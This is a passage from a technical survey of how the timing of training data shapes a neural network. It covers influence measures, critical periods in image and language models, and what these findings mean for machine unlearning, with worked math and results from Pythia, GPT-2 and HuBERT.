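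Scores for individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, where the rank correlation was at most 0.09. Results for whole types of data were more consistent. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues continued training from an early checkpoint without any worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. These results suggest that much of a single early example's effect is specific to one run, while a large and distinctive forget set can have an effect that appears across runs.

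Training is especially sensitive to small changes in its first steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on identical batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send them to different solutions, with a region of higher loss, called a loss barrier, on the straight line between them. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that an early disturbance of size $10^{-7}$ can lead to a substantial barrier.

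Under the product formula, a disturbance ten times as large leaves a gap ten times as large. But Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the networks was almost the same whatever the size of the disturbance, and did not show the exponential growth that a linear calculation would suggest. Removing almost any early example might therefore lead to a different solution, regardless of what the example contained. Because this kind of difference is due to chance, the counterfactual test averages over random seeds.

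Step size and optimizer also matter. For a simple class of models, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that near the largest step size at which training still converges, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights can change the outcome. The formula above describes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Wang and colleagues use plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam.

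### A worked example with two paths

The example below is invented and small enough to solve exactly. It is related to, but much simpler than, the multi-path linear networks that Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) analyze in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*.

A model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and predicts

$$f = s_1^2 x_1 + s_2^2 x_2.$$

Each input has its own path with two layers. Both layers of a path share one weight, which is why the weights are squared. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

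$$\frac{ds_1}{dt} = 2 s_1 x_1 (y - f), \qquad \frac{ds_2}{dt} = 2 s_2 x_2 (y - f).$$

Both weights start at 0.01. The early example is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $y = 1$. Since $x_2$ is zero, training changes only $s_1$. Training on this example stops when $s_1$ reaches 0.1, ten times $s_2$. The model then predicts $s_1^2 = 0.01$, so it has barely begun to learn the right answer.

All the later data is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, $y = 1$. Dividing each rate by its own weight gives

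$$\frac{1}{s_1}\frac{ds_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{s_2}\frac{ds_2}{dt} = 2(1-f).$$

Both weights grow by the same percentage at every moment, so $s_1$ stays ten times as large as $s_2$. Training ends when $s_1^2 + s_2^2 = 1$, which makes $s_1^2 = 100/101 \approx 0.990$ and $s_2^2 = 1/101 \approx 0.010$. Without the early example, the weights stay equal and each path ends at 0.5.

The finished model predicts 0.990 for the early example, almost entirely because later data strengthened a path that was already stronger. The gradient on the early example has shrunk to about 0.02. A retrained model would predict 0.5 for it. Both models predict 1 on the later data, so testing on that data would not distinguish them.

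The curvature explains why the head start lasts. Near the starting point, the loss on the later data has a curvature of about −2 in every direction, and the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ grows from 0.09 to 0.90. At the end, the curvature is 4 for changes to the total $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ and zero for changes that only shift the split between the paths. Later training therefore keeps the total at 1 and does not change the split. A single-layer model would have no negative curvature. If it started training on the later data with the same predictions for the two inputs, 0.01 and 0.0001, it would end with nearly equal predictions, 0.505 and 0.495.

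The first-order estimate greatly understates the effect of removing the early example. Slightly reducing the example's weight in training lowers the final $s_1^2$ at a rate of 0.045 per unit of weight, which suggests that removing the example would lower it from 0.990 to 0.945, but the true value is 0.5. Once one path dominates, slightly reducing its head start barely changes the result, so the estimate misses the large effect of removing the head start entirely.

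Suppose someone tries to unlearn the early example by gradient ascent and then repairs the model by training on the later data. Ascent lowers $s_1$ but doesn't change $s_2$. A natural place to stop is $s_1^2 = 0.5$, where the prediction for the early example matches the retrained model's. But $s_1$ is still about seven times as large as $s_2$, and repair preserves that ratio, so the paths end at 0.981 and 0.019.

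| Stage | Path 1, $s_1^2$ | Path 2, $s_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| After the early example | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| After the later data | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Ascent until path 1 is at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| Repair after that | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Ascent until the paths are equal | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Repair after that | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Retrained without the early example | 0.500 | 0.500 |

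Ascent can reach the right answer if it continues until both paths are at 0.010, because repair then takes each to 0.5. But at that point the prediction for the early example is 0.010, far below the retrained model's 0.5, so unlearning appears to have gone much too far. The gradient on the early example does not show when to stop either, because it depends only on $s_1$ and the right stopping point depends on $s_2$. If ascent continues until $s_1^2 = 0.0001$, repair gives 0.010 and 0.990, and the model ends up as lopsided as before, but in the other direction.

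Running ascent and repair at the same time, as in gradient difference, does not solve this. The retain term changes both weights by the same percentage, so it never affects their ratio, while the ascent term keeps lowering it. The split between the two paths becomes equal, then keeps shifting until the model uses only path 2.

This simple model leaves out factors that could weaken the effect. The later data always has $x_1 = x_2$, so it contains no information about how to split the output between the two paths. If it also included examples with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, only an equal split would fit, and training would erase the head start. Using Adam could also weaken the effect, because it tends to move weights by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. If the later data moved $s_1$ and $s_2$ by exactly equal amounts, the paths would end at about 0.56 and 0.44. Weight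 decay would not weaken the effect, because it shrinks both weights by the same percentage.

Real networks also start from random weights, so some paths are ahead by chance. With starting weights of 0.02 and 0.01, the paths would end at 0.8 and 0.2 without any early example. Later data in this model only strengthens an existing path, whereas scaffolding in a language model would build new abilities on top of it.

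## When in training data changes the final model most

Several groups have measured how strongly data influences a model at different points in training, and their results depend on how they define influence. One measure is highest in the first few percent of training, while another peaks more than a quarter of the way through. A third peaks each time the model learns a new kind of distinction.

Most of these experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models. Its developers published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training, and researchers can look up which text the model was trained on between one copy and the next.

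### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues developed data value embedding, a practical method based on the product formula for leaving an example out of one step. It gives each training example $z$ a vector $e_t(z)$, which estimates how the final weights would move if the example were missing from step $t$. The same vector can be used with any test loss.

The calculation starts at the end of training. Nothing comes after the last batch, so the vector for an example there is just its own step, $\eta_t\, g_t(z)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $g_t(z)$ the gradient on $z$. For an earlier example, the method subtracts a correction for every later example $z'$:

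$$e_t(z) = \eta_t\, g_t(z) - \eta_t \sum_{s>t}\; \sum_{z' \in B_s} \big(g_s(z') \cdot g_t(z)\big)\, e_s(z')$$

Here $B_s$ is the batch at step $s$. A single running matrix holds all the corrections, so the program doesn't compare examples in pairs. For a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the method needed 171 gigabytes of storage, even with compressed gradients. The developer has to save these gradients during training, although a cruder version can use saved copies of the model instead.

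The formula also shows how quickly similar later data can reduce an early example's influence. Suppose every later example has the same gradient $g$ as the early one, and $\eta \|g\|^2 = 0.01$. Each later example then multiplies the early one's influence by 0.99, so 37% of it remains after 100 examples and 5% after 300. This happens because a model that missed the early example would do worse on the next similar one, get a larger gradient, and learn more from it. This is different from forgetting, because the model can know a subject well even when no single document about it has much influence.

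### An early peak, a long low phase and a late rise

Wang and colleagues averaged the influence scores in each batch, measuring influence on the final model's loss on held-out text from the Pile. Influence was very high briefly at the start, while the loss fell rapidly, then stayed low for a long time before gradually rising to a high level again by the end of training.

They attribute the early peak to gradients, which are large in a new network and then shrink quickly. In their approximation, later training shrinks an early change at a rate set by the curvature, which they estimate from the squares of the later gradients. If gradients fall to a third of their size, the change therefore shrinks nine times more slowly. The first examples lose much of their influence but still keep more than those that follow. Once gradients level off, examples in the middle of training start with about as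 much influence as those near the end but lose more of it because more training follows them.

In one test, a passage about a military video game was both a training example and the test text. After GPT-2, an older language model, had gone through its training data once, the most influential example for this passage was a different one, about the history of war. The passage itself ranked first only after the second and third passes through the data, because in the first pass it had appeared during a phase when examples had little influence.

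The late rise disappeared when Wang and colleagues started from an existing pretrained GPT-2 and continued its training on the Pile.

The height of the early peak may also be overstated. Wang and colleagues divide each score by the learning rate, which sets the step size. In their runs, the learning rate climbed from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and fell towards the end, so dividing by it raises the scores at both ends of training. The scores also assume plain gradient descent, but the runs used AdamW, a version of Adam, and with AdamW large early gradients don't produce correspondingly large steps. The training program also capped the length of each gradient.

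*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of optimizer matters by leaving examples out of AdamW training. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the method's scores and the true effects was only 0.37 to 0.48, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for a version that follows AdamW's steps. In small image classifiers, even the corrected version ranked examples less accurately when more training remained, so its scores are least reliable for the earliest data.

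Wang and colleagues tested the effect of early data in a training experiment that does not rely on these scores. For each batch, they drew twice as many examples as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched the gradient on a small validation set. Selecting examples this way only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement. They report that every run still went through the whole dataset, so the improvement came from changing the order of the data. This is fairly direct evidence that early order matters, at least in a short run on 1% of the Pile.

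### Measuring progress towards the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a test loss. They score a training step by how much closer it brings the weights $\theta_t$ to their final values $\theta^*$:

$$C_t = \|\theta^* - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

Each step's score is then divided among the examples in the batch. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps, the average contribution was highest around step 40,000. Near the end, 8–10% of examples moved the weights away from their final values, compared with at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps.

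The kind of text that contributed most also changed. In the first half of training, texts on science and computing made up much of the lowest-scoring 5%. Later they became more common among the highest scorers, while literature became more common among the lowest. Nishida and colleagues found broadly the same crossover in 18 Pythia training runs, except for one faulty run. The runs covered models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and several random seeds. The relative contribution of difficult text, meaning text to which the largest finished model gave low probability, peaked in the middle of training.

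The crossover depends on the measure, however. It did not appear consistently when Nishida and colleagues scored examples by how well their gradients matched those on held-out text from a particular subject. The early scores are also less precise, because they are calculated as if all the steps between two saved copies of the model happened at the first one. In a 70-million-parameter model, the correlation with exact scores was about 0.6 early in training and 0.95 late.

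Distance to the final weights can also understate how much an early example matters, because the measure takes those weights as given. In the worked example with two paths, the early example caused the whole imbalance between the paths but accounts for only 17% of the total reduction in squared distance.

### Why influence can peak and change sign

Both of these measures can hide effects that change during training. An example may help the model with one thing and hurt it with another, or help at one stage and hurt later. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues measure the influence of one example on another at many points in training.

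They use the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted so that it can be applied to a single saved copy of a large network. It considers many possible settings of the weights near the saved copy and gives each setting $\theta$ a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(\theta)\Big),$$

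apart from a term that keeps $\theta$ close to the saved weights. Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the importance of that example, normally 1. Increasing $\beta_i$ slightly changes the average loss on another example $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

To estimate how training on example $i$ affects the model's loss on example $j$, a program makes many small random moves around the saved weights, favouring those that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on both examples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving example $i$ more weight in training would help the model with example $j$, and if one tends to rise when the other falls, it would hurt. Unlike the classical influence function, the covariance of the two losses can be used even when the loss is flat in some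 direction and the Hessian therefore has no inverse.

Now suppose the model is partway through a change from one kind of solution, $U$, to another, $V$, and the nearby settings include both. If $U$ has probability $\pi$, the covariance is

$$\pi\, \mathrm{Cov}_U + (1-\pi)\, \mathrm{Cov}_V + \pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^U - \mu_i^V)(\mu_j^U - \mu_j^V),$$

where $\mu_i^U$ is the average loss on example $i$ within $U$, and similarly for the others. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. If changing from $U$ to $V$ lowers both losses by 2, the last term adds 1 to the covariance at the midpoint and only 0.04 near either end. This produces a peak. If the change lowers one loss by 2 and raises the other by 2, the last term subtracts the same amounts, which can reverse the sign of the influence.

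The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the main theoretical gap remains how it relates to ordinary gradient descent, so they test its predictions by experiment.

### Animals, plants and a missing dog

The simplest test uses a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but hinders it once the network starts to separate mammals from birds. The dog's influence on what the network learns about each other animal peaks when the network starts to distinguish that animal from the dog.

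Lee and colleagues confirmed these patterns by retraining the network without the dog and by deriving the influence mathematically. They show the Bayesian influence function with the settings that best matched retraining, so the agreement looks slightly better than it would have in a blind test.

They then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The sensitive period came earlier for the sparrow. The same example had opposite effects at different times, as the theory predicts.

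But Lee and colleagues measured the loss during the 100 passes in which the dog was missing, not at the end of training. The experiment shows when the dog affects learning, but not whether its absence has a lasting effect. Its absence probably doesn't change this network's final predictions, because the dog returns afterwards and the network has enough capacity to fit all eight examples exactly.

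### Stages in language models

Lee and colleagues looked for the same effects in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, grouping tokens by their role in the text. At first, training on opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues also studied repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a model can predict that "B" comes next by copying from earlier in the text. In language models, attention heads move information between positions in a text, and those that do this copying are called induction heads. Influence between tokens that fit this pattern began to strengthen after only 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. In a second model, which they saved every 100 steps, influence between repeated random sequences rose sharply just after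 the induction heads began to form, while influence between sequences without repetition barely changed.

To test whether timing matters, a 3-million-parameter model was trained for 15,000 steps, with tokens in repeated patterns counting four times as much for 500 of those steps. All runs had the same starting weights and data order. Without this change, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Making the change at steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 caused them to form earlier, as early as step 5,000. Making it near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, even though it emphasised the data that induction heads are good at predicting.

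This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the missing dog, because some differences remained thousands of steps after the intervention. But the model was very small, and the experiment used only one starting point, so it can't show how much the results would vary by chance. Increasing the weight of some tokens is also a different intervention from removing data.

### Early influence and removable structure

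These experiments show that the effect of data depends on when in training it is used. The high average influence of early data is much weaker evidence that a particular forget set left structure behind in the model, because other text in its place might have had the same effect.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) come close to running the counterfactual test for induction heads. They used influence functions to find the training examples that contributed most to these heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, and the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. They then repeated the relevant part of training while blocking the gradients from the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the data. The heads formed later, whereas blocking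 the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

Eventually, though, the induction heads became about as strong as in the normal run. They still developed when Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients from a random 95% of examples during the period in which the heads normally form. Influential examples from earlier or later in training could also replace those from that period. The influential examples therefore mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. If these examples were the forget set, a model retrained without them would still have induction heads, so there would be little to remove. The result may not hold for rarer structures that only a small part of the data supports.

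*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of individual documents' scores may not equal the effect of removing those documents together. It cites an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half of all documents reduced it by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores reflected both real toxic content and other factors, such as common words that the documents shared with the toxic test text.

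Changing a large block of early data gives a more direct test. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on either English or one of four alternatives (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. At every size, the models that started on an alternative ended with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to early data taking up capacity that the model cannot easily reuse. However, the models that started on English also saw about twice as much of it. Each half of training was long enough for the loss to mostly level off, which reduces the effect of this difference but does not remove it.

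In their small image classifiers, the harm from early training on random labels nearly disappeared when the network was large enough. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* likewise reports that differences in training stability between data orderings narrowed in larger models. Both results suggest that timing may matter less when a model has spare capacity. Harwani and Zheng's language models did not show this pattern, perhaps because the amount of training data grew with the model.

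The best time to introduce data also depends on the behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with a standard way of generating text, models were safest when safety-related training began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a method that steers the model towards safe text as it writes, starting at the beginning worked best.

Studies differ on when models memorize text verbatim. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that models absorb sequences most readily 10–20% of the way through training and gradually forget earlier ones unless they see them again. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the memorization in Pythia models happens very early, before the models show basic generalization. Intervening on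 a small set of parameters that were influential early in training removed memorized text from the final model. So early influence can last and still be removable, at least when it is direct, such as exact text that the model can repeat.

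## Critical periods: whether later training can undo early effects

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which a lack of normal experience does permanent harm. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes during this time permanently damages its vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in artificial networks.

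They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For the first part of training, they shrank every image to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained on the original images for another 160 epochs (passes through the training data), so every network had the same amount of training on clean images, regardless of how long it had trained on blurred ones.

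Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network that had never seen a blurred image. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began much later.

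Not every disturbance had this effect. Networks that started with upside-down images or shuffled class labels caught up soon after normal training began. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so the early layers can learn features that remain useful. Replacing the images with pure noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images falsely teach the network that images have no fine structure. The filters in its first layer became smooth, responding only to coarse patterns, and stayed smooth if the blur ended too late.

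This resembles scaffolding influence, because the early images affected how the network processed all later ones. The harm was also greater in networks with more layers.

### Fisher information and the learning rate

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its weights. For weights $w$ and predicted probabilities $p_w(y|x)$, the total over all weights is

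$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)} \left\| \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \right\|^2.$$

The labels $y$ come from the model's own predictions, not from the training data. Changing a weight with little Fisher information barely affects the output, so Achille and colleagues use Fisher information to measure the effective strength of the network's connections.

In normal training, Fisher information rose steeply at first and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to a temporary blur rose and fell at about the same times. A normally trained network had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, but blurring the images for 100 epochs moved much of it to the last layers, which handle the coarse features that survive blurring. The information partly moved back after a short blur but stayed in the last layers after a long one, which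 Achille and colleagues describe as a loss of "Information Plasticity".

Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss. On this reading, the network passes through a narrow, sharply curved region early in training and then enters a wide, flat valley, which it can't leave even if the data changes later.

The evidence for this account is mostly correlational, and some of the fall in Fisher information may reflect the network's growing confidence, whether or not the network has become harder to change. For example, in a model whose only weight is the log-odds it gives to one of two classes, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that class. This falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

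A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate. It fell by 3% every epoch in the main experiment, so after 60 epochs on blurred images it was down to 16% of its starting value. With gradients of the same size, the next 160 epochs on clean images could move the weights only 16% as far in total as 160 epochs from the start of training.

To test whether the falling learning rate caused the critical period, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001. The critical period still appeared, though it lasted longer, so the falling rate could not be the whole explanation. But 0.001 was low compared with the main experiment's rate, which started at 0.05 and took about 128 epochs to fall to 0.001. The control therefore did not show whether a high learning rate after the blur would have repaired the network.

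### Competition between pathways

Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze exactly. In one kind, two pathways each multiply the input by a series of weight matrices, and the network adds the results. This generalizes the two-path example described earlier.

With suitable inputs and starting weights, the network learns each feature of the data separately. Suppose the data requires a feature to have strength $S$, and the pathways currently contribute $a$ and $b$. If each pathway has $D$ layers that start out equally strong, the equations reduce to

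$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\, a^{2-2/D}\,(S - a - b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = D\, b^{2-2/D}\,(S - a - b).$$

The factor $S - a - b$ is the part of the feature that the network still has to learn. Both pathways stop changing when it reaches zero, even if one of them has done nearly all the work. Before that, their growth rates have the ratio

$$\frac{da}{db} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{2-2/D}.$$

With one layer, the exponent is zero, so both pathways grow by the same amount. With two layers, it is one, which gives the constant ratio of the earlier example. With more layers, the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio between them increases.

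For example, suppose a temporary block on the second pathway leaves $a$ at 0.02 and $b$ at 0.01, and the feature needs a total strength of 1. Solving the equations gives these final contributions:

| Layers in each pathway | First pathway | Second pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.027 |

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a network with four layers in each pathway and blocking one pathway for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature. The network learns strong features first, so a block from epoch 400 affected only the weaker features it had not yet learned. A block from epoch 750 had a negligible effect. The learning rate was constant, so these lasting effects were not caused by a falling learning rate.

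The network ended up computing the same overall function in all three cases, and only the division of work between the pathways differed.

In Kleinman and colleagues' second experiment, early training did affect later performance. A network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100×100 table from 2,000 known entries, which is possible because the table combines a small number of underlying patterns. They trained the network first on a table with ten patterns and then on one with five. A long enough first phase made a three-layer network worse at filling in the second table, even after 30,000 further epochs. The harm disappeared when the network had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries.

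When few entries are known, many tables fit them, and early training affects which one the network learns. More entries rule out the wrong tables, much as more varied later data would have erased the head start in the two-path example.

### Restoring the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a different network, ResNet-18, and found the same lasting loss of accuracy. He then reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when the clean images began, which recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Higher restart values consistently gave better results. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs, when the scheduled rate was still higher than that, made the loss of accuracy worse.

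Networks that first trained on just 1,000 clean images, 2% of the dataset, did worse than normal even after 160 epochs on all the images. Resetting the learning rate eliminated this gap too.

Pawlak's results undermine the claim that no amount of further training can repair the damage. But the network needed 160 epochs of clean data at the full learning rate, as much as the comparison network needed to learn from scratch. A developer with enough compute to do that for unlearning could retrain the model instead.

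The lasting loss also depended on the type of disturbance. Without the reset, changes to brightness or colour saturation left no measurable loss, while moderate fog or Gaussian blur lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Pixelation and distortions of local texture lowered it more. As in the original experiments, the lasting harm came mainly from disturbances that affected the details early layers learn to detect.

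Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, counter that early blur can be useful. They started with heavily blurred images and gradually sharpened them over the first fifth of training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the error on normal images from 5.4% to 6.6% but lowered the error on images with noise, snow and other corruptions from 24.6% to 17.6%.

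Raj and Gandhi's method keeps blurring 20% of the images until training ends, so its results are weak evidence about lasting effects. Blurring 20% of the images throughout, with no special early phase, lowered the error on corrupted images to 18.0%, so the early phase added little. In another variant, they trained on blurred images for 20 epochs and then switched abruptly to clean ones, and the final error on clean images was 20.2%. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it learned from the blurred images, but that doesn't readily explain why it did badly on clean images after 180 epochs of training on them.

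### Second languages in text and speech models

People generally find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who stop using their first language rarely lose it completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models behave the same way, using GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). In the main experiment, the models trained on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish six times, then on 600 million tokens of English six times. Other models alternated between the two languages from the beginning.

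The models that started English late learned it about as well as those that had it from the start, or slightly better. Training on each language for 48 epochs instead of six did not produce a critical period either. When the models were trained on English first and then on German or Finnish, they quickly forgot almost all their English, unlike human adults.

Constantinescu and colleagues could produce both human patterns artificially. When training on the second language began, they penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for the first, which they identified using Fisher information. A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second. Without the penalty, training never made the weights this rigid.

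Each switch of language also came with a new optimizer, which discarded the old one's state and may have restarted the learning rate, as in Pawlak's remedy. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen in a single continuous training run.

It is also weak evidence about whether the first language left structure behind. *Lost but not erased* reports that speech models can lose a language and still keep traces of it. The English-only models in the main experiment did best, but they were also trained on twice as much English, so their advantage doesn't prove that training on German or Finnish did lasting damage.

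A smaller experiment on GPT-2 comes closer, because it kept the amount of English fixed and varied the first language. The eleven first languages included Korean, Spanish, Arabic and the programming language Java. Languages less closely related to English tended to leave the model slightly worse at predicting English text. Scores on a test of English grammar did not follow this pattern, and Java helped more than most human languages. Korean may leave other traces in such a model, but its effect on English seems to be small.

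Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, ran a similar test on HuBERT, a model that learns from speech recordings. They trained it on Japanese or French for 5,000 to 120,000 steps, then on English for another 120,000. Starting English later generally improved the model's ability to tell English sounds apart or left it unchanged, whereas a critical period would have made it worse.

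Even so, every model that began with another language did worse than one that trained for 120,000 steps on English alone. The first language may have done lasting damage, or the models may have learned English from worse labels. HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier version of itself assigned to the sounds, and for these models, a version trained on Japanese or French supplied the labels for English.

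Harwani and Zheng give clearer evidence that early training can harm a network even after it forgets most of what it learned. They trained image classifiers on random labels for 30,000 updates, then mostly on correct labels for 120,000. Afterward, the small networks had forgotten most of the random labels but still classified images less accurately than networks given correct labels from the start. The two tasks had separate output layers, so the harm was in the shared layers. In small networks, many of the units that responded most strongly during the random-label phase were also among the most active after the network learned the real task. Large networks, where the harm nearly disappeared, used more separate units for the two tasks.

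The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate was not responsible. However, every fourth update in the second phase used a new set of random labels, which may have helped preserve the early structure.

### From corrupted data to a forget set

Unlearning researchers already draw on these findings. *IDSISA* (2026) describes a method that ranks training examples by influence using a model trained for only three epochs, and cites critical-period research as evidence that early training largely determines the features a network uses. It acknowledges that this argument is weaker if the critical period lasts longer, some classes are rare, or the learning rate rises slowly at the start. In Achille and colleagues' experiments, networks recovered from blur that lasted far longer than three epochs, so their main features were not yet fixed after three epochs.

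The blur experiments are even harder to apply to unlearning. Blurring changes every image the network sees for dozens of epochs, whereas a forget set is usually a small part of the training data. The experiments also measure lost accuracy, but a network can regain its accuracy without matching the retrained model. Two classifiers that each label 94% of test images correctly can disagree on as many as 12% of them.

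Pawlak narrowed the first gap by corrupting only the images of one, two or five of the ten classes during the early phase. The later errors involved those classes. When he corrupted five classes, the network often confused them with the other five, but had no such trouble telling the always-clean classes apart. Overall accuracy could stay high, which makes this damage easy to miss. Pawlak concludes that resetting the learning rate is less effective against it, but he gives no figures for how much the reset helped. He also corrupted the images instead of removing them, and a network that never saw those images early on might behave differently.

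In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a forget set. They first trained small language models to predict the final contents of a stack from a sequence of instructions that add symbols or remove the most recently added one. They then trained the models on ordinary text. The stack data made up about 1% of the training tokens and contained no human language. The comparison models trained on the same amount of text without the stack data, so they serve as the retrained models if the stack data is treated as the forget set.

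The two kinds of model predicted text about equally well, but after fine-tuning on questions that require several steps of reasoning, the 135-million-parameter model with stack training scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gain was concentrated in questions where each step depends on the previous answer. Shinnick and colleagues found it at every point they tested during training on 2.7 billion tokens of text. Training on a queue, where the oldest symbol leaves first, did not produce the same benefit, so the details of the early data mattered.

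This is good evidence of scaffolding influence from a small, distinctive set of data. The text phase had its own optimizer and a full learning-rate schedule, so the early effect survived conditions much like Pawlak's reset. The effect did not show in the models' ordinary text predictions, only when they learned something new. The models were small, though, and 20 tokens of text per parameter is a short training run by current standards.

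Timing made a large difference. Shinnick and colleagues got smaller gains when they inserted the stack data a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the text, and no average gain when they put it at the end. That fits the idea that later learning builds on early structure.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is harder to interpret in this way, because starting the interventions later also meant less safety data in total. The amount of data can't be the only factor, since starting earliest did not produce the safest model with standard text generation. But this result does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of the safe text that came first.

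Shinnick and colleagues also found that mixing the stack data with ordinary text was much less effective than training on it first, in a separate phase. Most pretraining mixes its sources, so a forget set spread throughout training may leave much less structure in the model than the same data would in a single early block.

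## Early-formed structure found inside trained networks

The critical-period experiments mostly inferred lasting structure from how well a network performed afterwards. Two studies from 2026 looked for it inside the network. One trained speech models on one language, switched them to another, and searched for traces of the first. The other tracked individual features of two Pythia models throughout training.

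### A speech model that loses its first language

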